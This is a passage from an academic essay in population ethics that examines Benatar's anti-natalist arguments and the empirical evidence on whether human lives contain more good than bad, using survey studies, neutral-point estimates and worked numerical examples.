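All these methods compare going on living with dying, but we want to compare a life with never existing. This limitation matters more for population ethics than for health policy. Benatar would say that the methods can show at most which lives are worth continuing, and can't show that any life is worth starting.

Defenders of the total view can accept much of this evidence without ignoring the difference. If lifetime utility is the sum of how good each year is, a year that is no better or worse than being dead adds nothing, and a life made up only of such years is neutral. The point at which people would be indifferent to living another year should therefore also be the zero for whole lives, provided they consider only how good the year would be for them.

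But people also avoid risking death because they are afraid of dying, don't want to leave their children without a parent, and have plans they want to finish. None of this applies to someone who never exists. If a third of the $7.4 million reflects these motives, the remaining $4.9 million implies that a year of life is worth 3.25 years of consumption instead of 4.87, and neutral consumption rises from $290 to about $1,480. Religious belief could have the opposite effect, because someone who looks forward to an afterlife may demand less money to risk death.

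Some economists try to separate these things. Dupret and Plant's formula for the benefit of saving a life has one term for grief and another for the wellbeing of the person saved. If that person would live another 30 years at a satisfaction of 7, the benefit to them is 30 × (7 − 5) = 60 with a neutral point of 5, and 150 with a neutral point of 2. The formula then adds the benefit to their family. But this only helps if the people whose answers determine the neutral point didn't take their families into account.

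Adhami and colleagues' figures imply that an American would need nearly 5% more consumption to accept a life 1% shorter. To extend this from dying to never existing, they explicitly assume that the same person would need about 5% more to accept a 1% chance of never having been born. Wage data cannot test this assumption, because no employer can offer anyone that gamble.

They recognise that an extra year late in life might be worth more than an average year, because of the relationships and experiences people build up, or less, because of poorer health. They use half the usual value of a statistical life partly to allow for this, but we don't know whether half is too much or too little. They also adjust the curve in that test to keep every country at or above zero, so the test doesn't show how many lives would fall below neutral if the gap were large.

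The only direct evidence on the gap comes from the survey of 1,800 people, where the neutral point was 2.39 for "dying" and 2.54 for "non-existence". A difference of 0.15 would be too small to matter much. But the policies in the survey *saved* people from non-existence, which suggests that these people already existed. Participants may have taken "non-existence" to mean death, and if so, the similar answers don't tell us much about creating people. The questions also mixed several definitions of wellbeing.

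*Living Large or Long?* (Luttmer, 2024) describes a method that comes closer to judging whole lives. People choose between stories of completed lives with randomly assigned lifetime incomes and lengths. Readers don't face death themselves, so fear should affect their choices less. If they preferred shorter lives at very low incomes, we could infer that they thought the additional years were bad. But each story is about somebody who lived. To compare a life with none, researchers would have to offer a choice between a story and no story, and participants might understand that question in as many ways as they understand "non-existence".

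### Bad years and bad lives

Even if we knew the correct neutral point, we could not count bad lives from one round of a survey. Imagine two towns where everyone lives for 75 years and the neutral point is 2. In Easton, everyone spends 70 years at a satisfaction of 6 and 5 years at 1. In Weston, one person in fifteen spends their whole life at 1, and the others spend theirs at 6. If people's bad years are spread evenly over time, a survey on any given day will show one person in fifteen below neutral in both towns.

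| | Easton | Weston |
|---|---|---|
| People below neutral on a given day | 1 in 15 | 1 in 15 |
| Lifetime utility | 275 for everyone | 300 for fourteen people, −75 for one |
| People with lives not worth living | None | 1 in 15 |
| Total for fifteen people | 4,125 | 4,125 |

The total view ranks the towns equally, and both far above an empty population. The towns are very different for anyone who gives extra weight to miserable lives or accepts the procreation asymmetry. Researchers would have to follow the same people for years to tell the towns apart.

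Economists often assemble a lifetime from a single year's data. Jones and Klenow (2016), in *Appendix for "Beyond GDP?"*, compare their index to life expectancy, which combines the death rates of people of different ages today. Such an index can describe an average life, but it can't show whether the people who are badly off this year were also badly off ten years ago.

The two kinds of evidence also change differently with age. Viscusi (2020), in *Wellbeing measures of mortality risks*, points out that the value of a statistical life rises until middle age and then falls, much as consumption does, whereas happiness scores are lowest in middle age. The value may peak then because middle-aged people usually have more money, and so can pay more for the same improvement in safety, rather than because they value their lives more. We therefore can't take a high value of a statistical life at some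 age as a sign that those years are especially good.

Surveys also leave out people whose lives may have been the worst. The respondents are adults, so a child who lived for two painful years never appears among the low scores. Some of the most ill or distressed people can't take part either. This may not matter much for measuring how satisfied adults are, but if we want to know how many of the people we create will have negative lifetime utility, we have to estimate these missing lives separately.

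## Benatar's claim that human lives are worse than people think

Benatar's second argument for anti-natalism doesn't depend on the asymmetry. He argues that even the best human lives contain more bad than good, and that we mostly fail to notice this. He thinks most of us greatly overrate our lives, so we shouldn't trust what people report in surveys of life satisfaction.

If this is true, every lifetime utility is negative, and the total view ranks an empty population above any population of people like us. It could still rank the empty population highest if only some lives were negative, provided that the bad lives outweighed the good ones in every possible population.

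Benatar sets out the argument in three steps in his 2012 reply to critics. He first gives evidence that people are unreliable judges of their own lives, then lists the bad things they overlook. Finally, he argues that even if most lives are good, any new person might suffer something terrible, so having a child is like playing Russian roulette with the gun pointed at the child.

Evidence that people are unreliable judges of their own lives can't by itself show that those lives aren't good. Benatar accepts in *No life is good*, a short statement of his argument published by Philosophy Press, that people could exaggerate how good their lives are and still have good lives.

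### Optimism and memory

Benatar says that people expect their futures to go better than they will, remember good experiences more readily than bad ones, and mostly think their lives are better than average. In *Unrealistic Optimism About Future Life Events*, Neil Weinstein (1980) asked 258 students to compare their chances of experiencing 42 events with their classmates' chances. On average, they thought that good things were more likely to happen to them than to their classmates, and bad things less likely. They can't all have been right, but their mistake was about the future and about other people. Someone who wrongly expects never to get divorced may still judge accurately how good the past year was.

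Errors of memory matter more. Terence Mitchell and colleagues (1997), in *Temporal Adjustments in the Evaluation of Events*, questioned people before, during and after a trip to Europe, a Thanksgiving holiday and a three-week cycling tour. People looked forward to these events more than they enjoyed them, and afterwards remembered them as better than they had been. They did misjudge their experiences, because their memories didn't match what they had said at the time.

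In *What to Do on Spring Break?* (2003), Derrick Wirtz and colleagues got a less one-sided result. Students recorded their feelings during a holiday and later tried to recall them. They remembered the holiday as more pleasant than their records showed, as Benatar's claim requires, but also as more unpleasant.

In *How Best to Prevent Future Persons From Suffering*, Trisel makes several objections to Benatar, including that psychologists mostly study American undergraduates. Benatar answers that researchers have found the same illusions in other groups, including children and mill-workers. Trisel also cites studies in which Japanese participants were less optimistic about their futures. Benatar replies that these people might still have rosy memories, and that people without any such bias might judge their lives unfavourably. The last point may be true, but it is a guess about what such people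 would say and isn't evidence that their lives are bad.

### Getting used to things

After a misfortune, people's ratings of their lives usually fall and then recover at least partly. Benatar takes this *adaptation* to show that the ratings are unreliable, because they recover even when the person's situation hasn't improved.

*Lottery Winners and Accident Victims* (1978), by Philip Brickman, Dan Coates and Ronnie Janoff-Bulman, compared 22 lottery winners, 22 other people from the same area and 29 people with recent paralysing injuries. On a scale from 0 to 5, their average happiness was 4.00, 3.82 and 2.96. The injured people were clearly less happy than the others, though less unhappy than one might have feared. People often cite the study as proof that we can get used to almost anything, but each person answered only once, so it can't show how anybody's happiness changed.

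In *Long-Term Disability Is Associated With Lasting Changes in Subjective Well-Being*, Richard Lucas (2007) used two national surveys that questioned the same people every year to study 679 Germans and 272 Britons who had become disabled. Their happiness fell by between 0.40 and 1.27 standard deviations, a moderate to large drop, and recovered little in the following years.

When ratings do recover, people may feel as good as they did before, or they may feel worse and have lowered their standards. One way to tell which is to ask people about their mood as it happens instead of asking them to judge their lives. Jason Riis and colleagues (2005) did this in *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis*, giving handheld computers to 49 kidney patients on dialysis and 49 healthy people and asking about their moods repeatedly over a week. They found no evidence that the patients were in worse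 moods than the healthy people, although the healthy people expected dialysis to make them much less happy. The patients recalled their own moods fairly accurately, while the healthy people remembered theirs as worse than they had been.

The samples were small, so the study may have missed a slight difference in happiness between the patients and the healthy participants, with the patients less happy. The two groups may also have used the mood scale differently. But the study counts against the idea that adaptation is merely a change of standards, and its healthy participants erred in the opposite direction from the one Benatar describes.

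Whether adaptation involves a mistake also depends on what makes a life good. If wellbeing is pleasure, and a patient's mood really has recovered, the patient is right to report being as well off as before. But if health is good in itself, the patient has still lost something, however cheerful they are.

### Comparing ourselves with others

Benatar's remaining reason for distrusting people's ratings of their own lives is that they compare their lives with other people's, and so overlook misfortunes that everyone shares. If everybody's back hurt, few people would rate their lives lower because of it. This seems plausible, but it shows that people answer a comparative question, not that they are wrong about how much their backs hurt.

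Iddo Landau sees a tension between comparison and adaptation. A lottery winner becomes much richer than their neighbours, so if comparisons were decisive, the winner's score should stay high. Landau concludes in *Benatar on the Badness of All Human Lives* (2021) that each effect is partial, and that people's judgements are imperfect but still informative. Psychologists who study positive illusions usually describe them as mild.

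With a neutral point of 2, the illusions would have to make the average Finn overrate life by almost six points. Benatar could reply that the same illusions distort people's views about where the neutral point lies, but he would then need another way to find it, and pointing out that people are biased doesn't provide one.

Saul Smilansky defended people's assessments of their own lives by noting that people report more happiness in places where we would expect them to be happier. Benatar replied that we would see the same pattern if everyone added the same amount to an accurate score. He is right that the pattern can't rule this out, but we also can't infer from it whether people add half a point or six.

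### Feelings through the day

Benatar agrees that nobody can be wrong about whether they are in pain or feeling pleasure *now*, so reports of present feelings should be the evidence he has least reason to reject. Daniel Kahneman and colleagues (2004) tried to approximate such reports in *A Survey Method for Characterizing Daily Life Experience*. They asked 909 employed women in Texas to divide the previous day into episodes and rate their feelings in each one from 0 to 6. The table gives the averages for some common activities.

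| | Positive feelings | Negative feelings |
|---|---|---|
| Intimate relations | 5.10 | 0.36 |
| Socialising | 4.59 | 0.57 |
| Housework | 3.73 | 0.77 |
| Working | 3.62 | 0.97 |
| Commuting | 3.45 | 0.89 |

Positive feelings were much stronger than negative ones even on the way to work. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that everyone's life contains more bad than good. The women were relying on memory, but recalling the previous day is far less prone to error than recalling a whole life.

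The study has two more serious limits. These women were well enough to have jobs, and an average can hide a few people who were wretched all day. Also, subtracting one column from the other assumes that a point of misery matters as much as a point of enjoyment, which Benatar denies.

### More pain than pleasure

Benatar asks whether you would accept an hour of the worst possible pain in return for an hour of the greatest possible pleasure. Hardly anyone would, so he concludes that the worst pains are worse than the best pleasures are good. He adds that pains last longer than pleasures, since many people have chronic pain but nobody has chronic pleasure. He also argues that harm comes more easily than benefit. A stroke, for example, can destroy in minutes what someone took a lifetime to learn.

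These are good reasons to think that bad things are more powerful than good ones, but they don't show how much of each a life contains. Suppose every unit of bad counts for five units of good. A life with 100 units of good and 10 of bad is worth 100 − 50 = 50, while a life with 100 of good and 30 of bad is worth −50. Landau makes this point with Anna, who has many strong pleasures and only a few brief, weak pains. Anna would refuse the hour of agony like everyone else, but she never has to endure it. Benatar's claim is about *all* lives, so a single person like Anna would refute it.

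Benatar also points out that we spend much of our time tired, hungry, too hot, too cold, bored, anxious or in need of a toilet, and that we rarely think about these discomforts. He suggests that a species that never felt them would take them more seriously than we do. Perhaps it would, but it would also have to consider our friendships, jokes and good meals before deciding that the discomforts outweighed them.

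More serious harms are a better reason for pessimism. Trisel points out that about 94% of children are born without a serious birth defect, and cites a study in which 78% of primary care patients had not had persistent pain in the previous year. Benatar replies that the study covers only one year, and that most of us will eventually experience severe pain, assault, serious illness, disability or an early death. This is a fair correction, but someone who has five terrible years and seventy good ones can still have a life that is good overall.

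Trisel adds that pain can be useful, as when it makes us drop a hot pan. Benatar answers that useful pain still hurts, and that it would be better to get the warning without the pain. He also questions what use the pain of kidney stones was before treatments existed.

### Desires and objective goods

Benatar thinks his conclusion holds whichever account of wellbeing we accept. He argues that even if a good life is one in which we get what we want, we spend most of our lives wanting things we don't have. Many desires are never satisfied. Others take years of effort, and once we satisfy a desire, a new one soon replaces it.

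Marsh (2014) observes in *Quality of Life Assessments, Cognitive Reliability, and Procreative Responsibility* that billions of people want to see their families, talk to friends and hear music, and do so every day. Landau adds that some desires matter more than others. Thomas Edison supposedly failed more than nine thousand times before he made a working battery. If we simply counted satisfied and frustrated desires, the project would look like a disaster for him, but it satisfied the desire he cared about most.

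On an *objective-list* account, things such as knowledge, virtue and the appreciation of beauty make a life better whether or not we enjoy or want them. Benatar says we have very little of any of these. Even the best-educated person is much closer to knowing nothing than to knowing everything, and even the kindest could be far kinder. Our lives are also short compared with a thousand years of youthful vigour.

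This argument doesn't show that lifetime utility is negative. Knowing a little is better than knowing nothing, so a small amount of knowledge adds slightly to lifetime utility. Having little knowledge counts against a life only if we treat the knowledge we lack as bad, which means scoring the life by how far it falls short of perfection.

### Whether perfection is a fair standard

Trisel argues that we should judge lives by what the laws of nature allow, because once we use impossible standards, we have no principled way to decide how demanding they should be. Benatar replies that choosing the highest standard isn't arbitrary.

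He also rejects the idea that we should judge human lives by human standards. He imagines a species called *Homo infortunatus*, whose members suffer more than most humans. A member who complained would not be comforted to hear that anyone who suffered less would belong to a different species. This is a good reply to the view that hardships don't count if all humans share them.

But a life that is far from perfect isn't necessarily bad. Landau compares this with wealth. Warren Buffett is rich, even though he owns only a tiny fraction of everything on Earth and so is much closer to owning nothing than to owning everything. We can see how much better a life could be by comparing it with perfection, but to judge whether it is good we need a different standard, with a zero point between good and bad.

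### Whether we can be wrong about our own lives

Smilansky compares sincere reports of happiness to reports of pain, which nobody else can correct. Benatar thinks this confuses how we feel with how well our lives are going. Someone might be happy with their marriage because they don't know that their spouse despises them. If it matters whether the marriage is what it seems, they are wrong about how good their life is.

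Rivka Weinberg objects that we are all living human lives and can't assess them from outside. Benatar replies that we don't need to, because we already think that illness is bad and understanding is good, and only have to notice how much illness and how little understanding we have.

Benatar seems right that we can be mistaken about how good our lives are, at least if there is more to a good life than being satisfied with it. But we can be mistaken in either direction. A depressed person may think their life is worthless when it isn't. So the possibility of error is a reason to be less certain, and we need evidence about particular biases to tell which way the errors go.

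### Why a very bad life would be worth continuing

Benatar believes that all human lives are very bad, that some are worth continuing, and that others are not. Sušnik (2020) argues in *Why would very bad lives be worth continuing?* that Benatar's reasons never support all three claims at once.

Some of Benatar's reasons apply equally to everybody. We all die within a century or so. This might make every life very bad without making it pointless to carry on, but it can't explain why some lives are worth continuing and others aren't.

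Other reasons come from comparing lives with perfection. Sušnik asks why we should use a lower, human standard to decide whether to go on with a life if comparison with perfection is the objective way to judge it. We all fail by the standard of omniscience, so perhaps nobody's life is worth continuing and we are deluded about that too.

Finally, Benatar could say that some lives are good enough to continue, but then it is unclear in what sense they are very bad. Sušnik responds to Benatar's comparison with marking an essay by saying that a student who has passed would be puzzled to hear that the essay was very bad.

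Benatar answers that people who exist have an interest in continuing to exist, which only severe harms can defeat. *Introducing bipolar pessimism* describes his position as the view that life and death are both bad, and raises the question of how people can usually have this interest if even the best lives are very bad. Sušnik allows that the interest could make living better than dying. But most people already believe that living is better than dying, and this gives us no reason to think that life is bad.

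All three claims can be true if dying is a great evil in itself, apart from the good things it takes away, and is equally bad whenever it happens. We can then treat dying as a fixed harm that comes with being born. In the table below, this harm is 20 units.

| | Life so far | Still to come | Dying | Whole life | If they died now |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dora | 6 | 4 | −20 | −10 | −14 |
| Emil | 6 | −4 | −20 | −18 | −14 |

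Both lives are bad as a whole. Dora should go on living, because her remaining years are good and she will have to die eventually. Emil would do better to die now. This seems to answer Sušnik, and it would also make the total view favour an empty population, since both lifetime utilities are negative.

This argument is difficult to defend because dying would have to be bad enough to cancel everything good in the best human lives. If a happy life contained 500 units of good on balance, subtracting 20 for the badness of death would hardly matter. Few of us think that a long and happy life is a misfortune just because it ends.

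Without something like this fixed cost, "very bad" can mean either "far from perfect" or "more bad than good". In the first sense, a very bad life can easily be worth continuing, but its lifetime utility may well be positive, so the total view need not imply that an empty population is best. In the second sense, the total view does imply this, but Benatar has to show that the lives of people like Anna are more bad than good.

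### Evils that nothing outweighs

Daniel Pallies argues in *Pessimism and procreation* (2023) that having children would often be permissible even if existing made them worse off. His reason is that we can usually predict that they will approve of having been created, and respect for their attitudes can permit us to create them. He compares this to waking your wife to show her the funny position your newborn is sleeping in. She would be better off asleep, but you know she will be glad you woke her.

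Sauchelli (2025), in *Axiological pessimism, procreation and collective responsibility*, looks for a kind of pessimism that can withstand this reply. The argument relies on *supreme evils*, Sauchelli's term for events so bad that no amount of the goods now available to humanity could make up for them. For example, no number of symphonies or witty conversations would compensate for the years of torture, starvation and murder inflicted on millions of people in the Holocaust. The argument doesn't require that most lives are bad. It also doesn't rely on Benatar's asymmetry, which Sauchelli rejects because it gives us no reason to create even someone whose life would be blissful except for one mild headache.

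Supreme evils also add up, so two are worse than one. This matters because the past already contains several. If one were enough to make human history as bad as it could be, we would have no reason to prevent the next. The argument then runs as follows:

1. We have a collective responsibility to stop the procreation of a species that suffers and causes supreme evils.
2. Humans are such a species.
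3. So we have a collective responsibility to stop human procreation.
4. Not having children is usually one of the most effective ways to do this.
5. So, in most cases, we should not have children.

A child's later approval can't outweigh a supreme evil, so Pallies's reply no longer works. Even if your child is very unlikely to suffer or commit an atrocity, having the child helps to continue a species that will almost certainly commit more atrocities. Sauchelli thinks that a loose collection of people can share a duty if they can all do their part, it is clear what to do, and the sacrifice isn't disproportionate. For example, strangers at the scene of a car crash have a duty to work together to free the victim. Sauchelli argues that not having children also meets these conditions, because childless lives can be rewarding too.

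The duty is qualified, because ending procreation must not itself cause further supreme evils, and the last generation could suffer terribly as it aged. Sauchelli replies that we would have to make the decline as painless as possible, perhaps with future technology. In the meantime, the duty may not require much.

The argument's main weakness is its premise about responsibility. We have a duty to prevent atrocities, but most people would do this by preventing wars and removing tyrants, and would think it strange to do it by having no more children. Sauchelli needs to show that these political efforts will keep failing. The definition of supreme evils also covers only goods *currently* available, so it leaves open whether better future goods could outweigh those evils.

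The idea of supreme evils is also incompatible with the total view, on which enough good can outweigh any evil. If there are supreme evils, a world with a trillion happy people and one supreme evil would be worse than an empty world. There must also be some point at which a few more victims turn an evil that good can outweigh into one that it can't. Sauchelli accepts that this boundary is vague but says that the worst atrocities are clearly past it. In a footnote, Sauchelli denies believing that we should end humanity and mentions a plan to criticise the argument if time allows.

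### If some lives are bad and many are not

The evidence fits a more modest pessimism better than Benatar's. People make some errors in their own favour, and a few lives are dreadful from start to finish, but many others seem good. Suppose 90 out of 100 people have a lifetime utility of 10 and the other ten have −20. The total is 900 − 200 = 700, so on the total view this population is much better than an empty one. With a critical level of 2, which subtracts 2 for each person, the total is still 500.

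The total depends on how bad the bad lives are as well as how many there are. If each bad life were worth −100, the total would be 900 − 1,000 = −100, and an empty population would be better. If good lives are worth *g* and bad lives are worth −*b*, the total is positive as long as the share of bad lives is below *g*/(*g* + *b*). That is a third when *b* is 20 and one in eleven when *b* is 100. Even when *b* is 100, making five of the ten bad lives good would raise the total to 450, so the empty population would be best only if we couldn't do this or anything like it.

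An empty population would be best in all of these cases if good lives counted for nothing, or if the critical level were above 10.

Benatar's Russian roulette argument would also still apply if he were only partly right about how bad human lives are. A couple whose child had a 10% chance of a life worth −20 and a 90% chance of one worth 10 could reply that the expected value is 7. Smilansky points out that people accept considerable risks in their own lives. Benatar answers that they choose those risks for themselves, whereas a child has no say. Smilansky also suggests that a person whose life goes badly can end it. Benatar calls this callous, because suicide is agonising to contemplate and devastates those left behind.

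Marsh draws a more limited conclusion from the psychology. If we are poor judges of our own lives, few of us are likely to be good judges of whether someone else's life will be worth starting. This gives prospective parents a reason to consider the particular risks their child would face, such as a painful hereditary disease or a famine, instead of relying on how cheerful they feel about their own lives.
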